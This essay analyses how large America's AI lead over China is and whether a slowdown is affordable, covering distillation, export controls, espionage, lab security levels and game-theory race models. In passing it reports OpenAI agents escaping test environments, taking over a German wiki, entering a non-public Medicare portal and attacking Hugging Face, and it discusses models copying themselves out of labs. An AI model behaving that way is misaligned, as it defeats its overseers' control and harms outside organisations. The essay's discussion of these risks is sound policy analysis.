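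These are Anthropic's own counts, and Anthropic wants Congress to make large-scale distillation illegal. The American government agrees that such distillation is happening. In a joint advisory that same month, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models, KPBS reported.

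China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, saying that many AI companies use distillation and that Washington was seeking a monopoly. Chinese officials had said much the same at a meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July, according to The Straits Times. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, and that OpenAI sells customers tools for doing so. The American complaint is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of service. Whether that counts as theft matters for sanctions but not for the effect of a slowdown, because a company learns as much from a model with or without permission.

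It is harder to establish how much these campaigns helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns disclosed in February "very mixed", and adds that most distillation is fairly harmless work such as cleaning up existing data. Beren (2026), who distilled models at the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and that the big gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. If he is right, a Chinese company still needs a great many chips to make the most of what it copies.

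American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to be enough, because the reasons for distilling remain. Anthropic has claimed that closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation could together secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

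In the half-the-gap model, enlarging America's lead by stopping distillation would not allow a longer slowdown, though many people in Washington assume the slowdown could lengthen in proportion to the lead. A China that cannot copy starts 14 months behind and gains half a month every month, so it draws level after 28 months. A China that copies starts seven months behind and gains a quarter of a month every month, so it also draws level after 28 months. Stopping distillation would give America a larger lead along the way, eight months instead of four after a year. That is worth having, but China would no longer slow down when America does.

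In July ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other firms' models, which makes it a test of how a Chinese developer fares without distillation. He reasoned that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance pass the leaders, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, as paraphrased in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Fear of the White House may have been another motive. Zhang conceded that the decision was causing the company to fall behind, which suggests that distillation had helped. If ByteDance is back among the best Chinese developers in a year, the case that Chinese AI depends on American models will look much weaker.

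### Limiting research or holding back releases

ChinaTalk compares two kinds of rule. One limits what companies can put into research, for instance by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. The other lets them build at full speed but makes them hold back finished models for testing.

On IFP's curve, each time American labs halve their research compute, they lose 3.25 months of the lead that compute alone would provide, so one halving cuts that lead from 13 months to 9.75. The actual lead falls from 6.5 months to about 4.9 if drafting still closes half the gap, or to 3.25 if drafting still recovers a full 6.5 months. The second estimate seems too pessimistic, since there is less to copy when the gap is smaller. ChinaTalk concludes that limits of this kind would eliminate much of the lead but probably not all of it.

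A company that halves its research compute and then lets it grow as before loses those months only once. But under a fixed ceiling, America would lose another 3.25 months of its compute lead each time China doubled its compute.

Ordinary safety rules would barely shorten the American lead. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the testing and reporting rules under discussion in late 2025 would add 1 to 2% to the cost of a training run, which would reduce a compute advantage of 10 to 1 to about 9.8 to 1. On IFP's curve, that is a loss of three days.

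Holding back releases affects the lead differently. If drafting is worth about six months to China and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies have nothing new to copy during that time, while American research continues. ChinaTalk expects the real gap to stay about the same and thinks it might even widen. Some people who don't want to slow development also support holding back releases. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, proposes delaying some public releases so that the American military has exclusive use of the best models for a while.

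An extra six-month hold would look terrible, though. American releases are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so at first the newest American model on sale would be only about a month ahead of its best Chinese rival. Journalists would write that China had caught up, and American companies could disprove it only by describing models that nobody outside the companies could use.

More seriously, holding back releases does little about the dangers that led Amodei to call for a slowdown. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not after a release, and AI systems speed up AI research inside the companies that build them. The policy sacrifices little of the lead because it doesn't limit that research. For this reason, ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing and suggests combining it with limits on research.

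Amodei's waiting period falls between the two, since it keeps a new model out of capabilities research for a time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate its effect. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasted, would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Its six-week delay to a training run would postpone them by only two or three days. Lifland stresses that these are middle values from very wide ranges. Still, all of these delays are shorter than a seven-month lead, with China going at full speed throughout.

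### Whether a steadier pace costs any speed

Parrack argues that pacing might slow America little or not at all, because haste causes accidents that lead to delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Over the summer of 2026 its agents escaped from their test environments, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A company that worked more steadily and avoided these setbacks might get just as far.

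That is plausible for mild pacing. A company that loses two months of the year to emergency stops makes ten months' progress, or 83% of full speed. It would get just as far by working at a steady 83%, but at half speed it would make four months less progress each year. It is also unclear whether a slower pace would have prevented these accidents, which may have more to do with how OpenAI isolates its tests than with how fast it trains its models. OpenAI's American rivals kept working, so the American frontier lost less time than OpenAI did.

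Parrack's other main argument, which does not depend on accidents, is that companies could keep running their existing models while their research slowed. In the earlier example, America has 900 units of compute and China has 100. If China uses 50 for research and American companies together use the same amount, America has 850 left for running AI and China has 50, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack expects this to give America far more AI workers in its economy and several AI defenders for every attacker. But the ratio would be lower if several American companies each used 50 units for research. And no number of defenders would help against an attack that only a better model could stop.

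### Objections

Chinese companies innovate as well as copy. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, was a real advance, and AI Under Heaven credits China with leading the world in research on efficiency. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that some observers took Kimi K3's release as proof that Chinese companies were no longer simply imitating.

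ChinaTalk replies that labs with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with less to find new methods faster. It adds that Chinese discoveries also spread to America. Chinese researchers tend to be modest about their chances. eWeek reported that speakers at a Tsinghua University conference put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking leaders such as OpenAI within three to five years at under 20%. The speakers presumably assumed that OpenAI would not slow down.

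A sharper version of the objection is that the lead depends on the best Chinese developer, not the average one. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that start-ups distil because they are desperate for good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. The large companies also have the most chips. If one of them could manage without American models, China's progress would hardly slow, however much the start-ups suffered. The article noted in support that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign of all, which suggests that even the large companies find distilling worthwhile.

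Beijing might also respond to an American slowdown by pooling its chips, which is the most direct way for China to go faster than it does today. In the same example, China's leading lab has 31 of the country's 100 units. Giving it all 100 would add about 1.7 doublings, or five and a half months on IFP's curve, and would remove most of a seven-month lead before any slowdown began. But a pooled China might match the best American model and have little compute left to run it. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, compares chips to production lines, because a country with few of them can still make one flagship product but not many copies. China would also have to neglect the spread of AI through its industries, which Chan says its policymakers care about more than a race to human-level AI. America would need to notice the pooling in time, and IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop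 their own means of monitoring foreign compute.

A slowdown during which export controls failed would be worse than a failure of either policy alone. Astral Codex Ten cites an IFP projection that selling advanced Nvidia chips to China would cut America's advantage in newly added compute from at least 10 to 1 to about 2 to 1. If the ratio of total compute fell the same way, America would lose roughly seven and a half months, its entire lead. Tighter controls would extend the lead. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, IFP estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its compute by renting abroad and a further fifth through smuggled chips. Losing both sources would set China back by almost three months on the same curve. Tencent's president has said that the new rules will slow the training of its models, although the big companies have stockpiles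 and middlemen may find other places to rent. People who fear losing to China should therefore worry more about chip sales than about safety testing, yet some of the loudest opponents of a slowdown have favoured selling more chips.

Slowing down would also reduce the revenue that American companies use to buy chips. ChinaTalk accepts that they would lose revenue but doubts that Chinese companies would gain it. Many Chinese models are free to download, so an American business that switched to one could run it on American servers and pay the developer nothing. Limits on research would let American companies keep selling their current products. A long hold on releases would cost them more, because customers would be comparing an American model with a Chinese one that was almost as good and much cheaper.

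All these sums depend on full speed staying the same, and recursive self-improvement would change that. If AI systems tripled the speed of research, a seven-month lead would equal 21 months of progress at today's rate. The country that got there first could pull far ahead, so giving up a few months beforehand might matter enormously. Some of this favours America, since research done by AI depends even more on compute, and Chinese researchers told Hindustan Times that companies which rely on distillation may lack the infrastructure for it. Getting there first is also an advantage only if the systems stay under control, which Amodei doubts.

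Even so, it would be reckless to plan on using up the whole lead. If America planned to return to full speed when its lead fell to three months, it could run at half speed for eight months with China at full speed, or for 16 months with China at three-quarters speed. If the lead is really five months, at the low end of the careful estimates, the eight months would shrink to four.

A long slowdown also postpones dangerous AI by less than its length suggests. Running at half speed for 28 months delays American progress by 14 months. In the same model, a complete stop would cause the same delay, because China would catch up after 14 months. However much America slows, the longest delay it can gain before China catches up is the time by which China would trail on its own. That is ample for the waiting periods Amodei proposes, but Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many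 years, which no version of the American lead could cover. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown that included China.

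## What espionage does to the argument

The estimates of how long America could slow down assume that Chinese companies have to work for their progress, even if only by distilling American models. A spy who copied a frontier model outright could close the gap in a day. Parrack, who thinks America has time to pace its research, accepts that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can erase most of it overnight.

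Past thefts are no reason to lower the seven-month estimate, though. Epoch compares the scores of released models, so the estimate already reflects anything Chinese companies stole and used in those models. The third premise has to be about future theft, or about stolen models that someone in China is running in secret.

### What there is to steal

Model weights are the most obvious target. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) explains that they are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief with the weights would need only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its basic structure, which the weights might reveal. The thief could also run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

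But stolen weights give a rival only one model, which loses value as better models appear. Research ideas stay useful longer, because a better training method improves every later model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. For a rival one year behind in ideas, stealing them all would therefore help as much as tripling its chips, which is worth about five months on IFP's curve. The real gain would probably be smaller, since American companies publish some of their ideas and Chinese researchers have many of their own.

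Ideas are also harder to guard than model weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes and can stay on a few servers, but someone can explain an idea in a conversation, and dozens of people may need to know it. Training code falls between the two. Stolen code would save a rival months of engineering, but the rival would still need the chips and data to use it.

Chip designs would help China less than one might expect, because its factories lack the most advanced chipmaking machines. The software that makes thousands of chips work together could be more useful to companies that have to make up for weak chips by using more of them.

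### How well the labs could resist

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone access a model's weights. Attackers have already used most of them somewhere. RAND then defined five security levels, based on which attackers each level should keep out.

| Level | Attackers that the system should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
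| SL3 | criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state agencies, which can each run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

If a model could decide which country leads in AI, stealing it would presumably be a top priority, so the relevant security level is SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists who are years ahead of public knowledge and spend years on the job with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's benchmark for stopping such an attacker includes eight independent layers of security, compared with two for SL3, and a completely isolated network for all weights except those in use by customers. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and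 that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep anyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale organises expert opinion, and nobody has tested it against a real operation of that size.

Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which level they have reached, because that information is not public, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. The speaker also mentions in passing, without naming a company, that some researchers still keep weights on their laptops, which would fail even SL2, where weights stay on servers.

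Thiergart and colleagues provide firmer evidence. Their task force, whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, wants to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so the companies have presumably not reached it yet. In March 2026 it found that commercial AI chips still fell short, partly because their makers do not plan for attackers who can physically reach them. Parrack says that without help the companies are not on course to withstand an attack by a state, but relies on the 2024 RAND report. On this evidence, a determined Chinese operation against an American lab would have a good chance of success, though no one knows how good.

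### What the courts have established

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom prosecutors first charged in March 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The department's list of the material includes no model weights.

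While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

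Less than seven months after the verdict, on 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but kept the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires a defendant to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's finding that prosecutors had not proved this for the period when Ding was copying the files. Ding did not apply to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023, when he wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure.

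On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too light for a systematic theft. In October the American government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against his conviction.

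The courts have established that an insider stole valuable secrets and meant to use them in China, but not that the Chinese government was behind the thefts. The Justice Department's account of the trial mentions no Chinese system built with the material. *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Chhabria called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". But they worked, which reflects poorly on Google's security at the time. Ding still had the files eight months after the last upload, when he downloaded them to his own computer and resigned.

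RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. It does not attribute either leak to a government. The lack of a proven Chinese theft of frontier weights is only weak evidence that none has happened, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

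### The allegations around Nvidia

The evidence in the Nvidia affair of November 2026 is much weaker than in the Ding case. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed China had recruited an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, to spy on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and possibly to influence policy through him. NPR stressed in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026) that it had not independently confirmed the report. China's foreign ministry called the allegations baseless and part of a smear campaign.

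Nvidia at first described Huang's dealings with the executive as ordinary contact with a customer. Its board opened an investigation on 8 November, and four days later the company announced Huang's resignation. By mid-November, nobody had publicly identified any lost secrets. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its trade secrets or national security, according to NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?* The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said investigators had not determined whether the executive was a spy.

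Some of the people who handled the intelligence also had a stake in it. NDTV Profit cites a Washington Post report that a classified memo overseen by Secretary of State Marco Rubio stated the CIA's findings more assertively than the agency had. A former official told the Post that some of Trump's national security team wanted to destroy Huang's influence over the president, which Huang had used to argue for selling chips to China. The suspicion may still be correct, but it needs confirmation from someone who was not trying to win the argument over chip sales.

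Even if every allegation were true, the affair would mostly be about chips. The Information reported that companies connected with the executive had helped move at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. By comparison, Nvidia's declared revenue from customers based in China was $7.9 billion in the three months to July, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). The Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed over possible smuggling. Chips that reach China this way add to its compute whether American labs race or slow down, and the remedy is to enforce export controls.

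### Whether theft is a reason to race

Suppose secrets leak so easily that China can copy each new American model within weeks. American labs would then set the speed for both countries. Racing would give America a lead of a few weeks and bring both countries to dangerous systems sooner, while slowing to half speed would slow China too. America would keep one advantage, its greater compute for running the same models. Chinese espionage is therefore a reason to race only if it is effective enough to threaten America's lead but still allows a lead to last.

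If the labs can protect their secrets given enough time, a slower pace gives them more of it before they build the model most worth stealing, which is probably one that can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues design their standard mainly for a lab close to building such a model. They say that secure buildings and chips need years of planning and that labs cannot add them at short notice.

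The time gained is modest, however. A year at half speed postpones such a model by six months, and Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period would gain about two months. Both are much shorter than the two or three years the task force may need, so a slowdown of this size would help only companies that had already started.

A company could also build secure data centres without slowing its research at all, but the stricter measures interfere with daily work and so slow development. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels of protection for ideas to involve isolated facilities, government-style vetting of staff (which can easily turn into suspicion of anyone born in China) and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company that adopted all this alone would fall behind its American rivals. Rules for the whole industry, such as the capability thresholds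 in Amodei's November outline, would remove that disadvantage.

Most likely, some thefts succeed and others fail, so the answer depends on how often they succeed. Suppose the lead is seven months and, as in the earlier example, drafting closes half the gap. If nobody steals anything, the lead after a year is still seven months at full speed, and the table below shows the lead at two slower paces.

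Suppose next that one successful theft wipes out the whole lead, and let p be the chance of such a theft during the year. The expected lead is the lead without theft multiplied by (1 − p). If labs that slow down use the time to cut p to 10%, the results are as follows:

| American pace for a year | Lead without theft | Expected lead at 10% risk | Risk at which full speed does no better |
|---|---|---|---|
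| four-fifths speed | 5.8 months | 5.2 months | 25% |
| half speed | 4 months | 3.6 months | 49% |

If labs working at full speed had a one-in-three chance of having their best model stolen, America could expect a larger lead if they worked at four-fifths speed and fixed their security. At half speed, the expected lead would be smaller than at full speed, even with the security fixed. If the chance of theft at full speed were only 15%, full speed would give a larger expected lead than either slower pace, and the argument for slowing down would have to rest on safety alone.

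The break-even points rise to 43% and 91% if a theft removes only half the lead, which may be more realistic when the thief has fewer chips. All of these figures also assume that the slowdown improves security. A company that slowed its research without improving its security would give up part of its lead without reducing the risk of theft.

### A thief who does not slow down

The threat of theft is the strongest reason for urgency when the thief ignores the slowdown. Suppose an American company builds a model that can do most AI research, worries that it is unsafe, and drops to half speed while its staff study it. China then steals the weights and puts the model to work at once.

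On Parrack's figures, a leading Chinese lab with the same model would then do research about as fast as the American lab running at half speed. But if the Chinese government pooled the country's compute, the Chinese project could run at nearly full American speed and be almost six months ahead after a year. It would also be relying on a model that its makers had thought unsafe, and nobody would be obliged to keep the makers' safeguards.

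Racing does offer some protection, because a stolen model goes out of date. At half speed, American labs would take 14 months to advance as far beyond the stolen model as they would in seven months at full speed. They could return to full speed when they discovered the theft, but they might not discover it in time. RAND says that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undetected for years.

On the other hand, a country that races builds the dangerous model sooner, so its labs have less time to prepare and thieves have a more valuable target. Holding back the model's release doesn't prevent theft, because the weights are on the company's servers either way. The scenario supports securing a lab before it builds such a model at least as strongly as it supports working at full speed afterwards.

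Some of these precautions would also help against the AI systems themselves. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as another kind of insider threat, and say the defences against it overlap substantially with those against foreign states. OpenAI's agents repeatedly escaped from their test environments over the summer, which makes this overlap a practical reason to do the security work, whatever one thinks of China.

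### Chinese fears of American spying

The Chinese government worries about espionage too. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain them. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused America's National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps the country's standard time.

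Such accusations are plausible, though outsiders cannot check most of them. RAND cites a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. China also suspects that Washington uses spying claims to justify policies it already wants. According to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after Chinese spy scandal* (Isaacson, 2026), China's foreign ministry told the United States after Huang resigned to stop using the allegations as a pretext for restricting technology.

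American spies have less technology to gain from Chinese labs, because those labs are behind. They could still learn how far behind the labs are, or sabotage their work. A Chinese official who feared this could argue that China must not slow down because the Americans would exploit any pause, which is the same argument American officials make about China.

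## When rivalry makes racing the rational choice

If American and Chinese officials each expect the other side to exploit a pause, both countries may race even though both would rather slow down. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this happens. Whether it does depends largely on how much a country would gain by racing while its rival held back.

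### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose that America and China each choose between restraint, meaning a real slowdown, and racing at full speed. We can score each outcome by how good it is for each country. If both choose restraint, each scores 4. If both race, each scores 1, because both face the dangers of haste and neither gets far ahead. A country that holds back while the other races scores 0. Suppose also that racing alone scores 5. In the table, America's score comes first.

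| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| America races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever China does, America scores one point more by racing. It gets 5 instead of 4 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and score 1, when both could have scored 4 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise unless it expects some penalty.

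Now suppose that racing alone scores only 3, perhaps because the winner might end up with an AI system that it could not control.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| America races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

America's best choice now depends on what it expects China to do. Let p be the probability that China shows restraint. Restraint then gives America 4p on average, and racing gives it 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so restraint is better if p is more than 50%. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, so each must decide whether to trust the others or hunt a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, in which both countries show restraint or both race, because neither would then gain by changing course alone.

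How confident America must be that China will hold back depends on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff is 2, America should hold back when it thinks the chance that China will do the same is greater than one-third. If the payoff is 3.5, the chance must be greater than two-thirds. If it is 4 or more, even certainty that China will hold back would not give America a reason to do so.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) attribute the first table to people who want America to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. They reject that table, partly because they think racing makes rivals more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman (*The Manhattan Trap*, 2024) also argue that the second table is closer to the truth, and call the situation a trust dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*,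 2026) argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

Supporters of a race tend to believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a race makes war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and the weakening of liberal democracy more likely. The risk of war follows most directly from these assumptions, because a state that puts survival first has a reason to attack if it sees that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this risk seriously but doubt that either nuclear power would lightly start a war over what might look like harmless research.

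The argument works only against people who expect the prize to be enormous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Under the "dominance" doctrine, the first country to build superintelligence can control it and gains overwhelming power, so racing alone might be worth far more than 4. Under the "extinction" doctrine, nobody can control it, so racing alone is worth very little, or less than nothing. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over much human work without upsetting the balance of power, and countries compete for ordinary economic gains.

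So people who agree about how powerful AI will become can still disagree about which game America is in, because they disagree about whether AI's makers could control it. Suppose that winning alone with a safe system is worth 5, that mutual restraint is worth 4 and carries no risk, and that a disaster is worth 0, no worse than being left behind. Racing alone is then worth less than mutual restraint once the chance of disaster passes 20%. If a disaster is worth −5, the threshold falls to 10%.

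### Cutting corners to win

Besides racing or stopping, real developers can choose how careful to be. The best-known model of that choice is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of *capability*, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of *safety*, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

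A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But if it wins anyway, it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting corners when the gain and the cost are equal:

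s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

The parameter μ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. With two teams and μ = 2, neither team takes any risks.

When the teams know more, a disaster usually becomes more likely. The table gives the chance of a disaster for two teams and μ = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

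| What each team knows | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about anyone's capability | 50% | 0% |
| only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it gambles. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. If the leading team is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake it by setting its safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's. It will hold back only if the extra risk outweighs the gain from winning, and the leader can ensure that it does by keeping its own safety level down to Δ ÷ e. When the two teams are nearly equal in capability, Δ is close to zero, and so is the leader's safety level. The teams would have been more careful if they had not known the race was close.

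Keeping rivals ignorant of each other's progress isn't a workable policy, since anyone can look up model scores. The formula Δ ÷ e, the lead divided by the hostility, is more useful because it shows two ways to make the leader safer. Doubling America's lead or halving the hostility would let its developers be twice as cautious. People who want tighter chip controls and people who want better relations with Beijing can both cite the model, but a policy that enlarges the lead may also increase the hostility, which would cancel some of the benefit.

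The model leaves out a lot. Each team chooses only once, so it can't reward a rival's restraint or respond to its haste. Teams in the model also learn nothing about how to make AI safer by waiting, though the chance to learn this is the main reason Amodei and others give for slowing down.

### When the country behind gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states in which a disaster harms both. Their knowledge grows partly by luck, so the state behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, use a powerful but dangerous version now, or use a weaker, safer one now.

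In this model, whether a close race is the most dangerous kind depends on how hostile the two states are. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind for cutting corners to help, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it draws level. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles by cutting corners, and the danger falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, while those a little behind know they can still win only by cutting the corner.

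China, seven months behind and treated as an enemy, looks like the competitor that might cut corners on safety. If so, adding a few months to America's lead could make China more reckless, while adding several years might discourage it from taking such risks. The model does not measure a lead in months, so we cannot use it to determine whether the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would be enough. But it does count against the common assumption that every increase in America's lead makes the world safer.

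Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements reliably reduce the danger only once the technology is already fairly safe. When a dangerous technology becomes a little safer, states may start to use versions they would otherwise have left alone, so the total danger falls less than expected or even rises. This result should worry people who hope that technical safety work alone will solve the problem.

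### Whether danger makes rivals slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when the danger of racing would lead rivals to stop out of self-interest. They model two companies, but think the results may also apply to America and China.

Each company picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within the level that safety knowledge covers. Beyond that point, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

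A company's profits grow with its own capability, at rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at the smaller rate β. If both companies race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace themselves to safety knowledge, which advances at a fraction g of full speed, their profits grow at g × (α − β). Pacing therefore costs each company (1 − g) × (α − β) in profit growth, and is better for both if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is larger than that. For example, if racing would make profits grow by 30% a year and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, pacing costs 15 percentage points of growth, so it is better for both companies if racing carries a risk of more than about 15% a year.

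Even when pacing is better for both companies, each could still be tempted to race while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, the companies can only end up racing. When it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, either outcome is possible, as in the stag hunt, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

In the pacing outcome, the trailing company always races until it catches up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety level and then waits. If America and China behaved the same way, an American pause could make sense even while China raced, and China's racing would not prove that it had rejected pacing. But a government that fears domination has more to lose by falling behind than a company that fears lower profits.

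Information makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, at least when it is about what a rival is doing now. A company that can hide new capabilities for a time can build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more helps the teams so little partly because they cannot respond to each other at all.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that rivals race no matter how terrible the catastrophe would be. To see how this can happen, suppose that whoever deploys a powerful AI first wins a prize V unless there is a disaster, which has probability q and means a loss of D for each side. Deploying first is worth (1 − q) × V − q × D. If the rival is certain to deploy instead, with the same chance of disaster, staying behind is worth −q × D. The difference is (1 − q)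 × V, which doesn't depend on D because a disaster would hit both sides whoever deployed first.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival is "certain to deploy instead". If the rival would also wait, deploying first adds the whole danger, and a large enough D is a good reason not to deploy. So the two papers disagree mainly about whether one side's restraint reduces the risk. For America, that depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American models. The more they do, the more American restraint reduces the danger rather than only postponing it.

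In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's work. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A simpler estimate, in which relying on the leader's work halves the gap, also gives 12 months.

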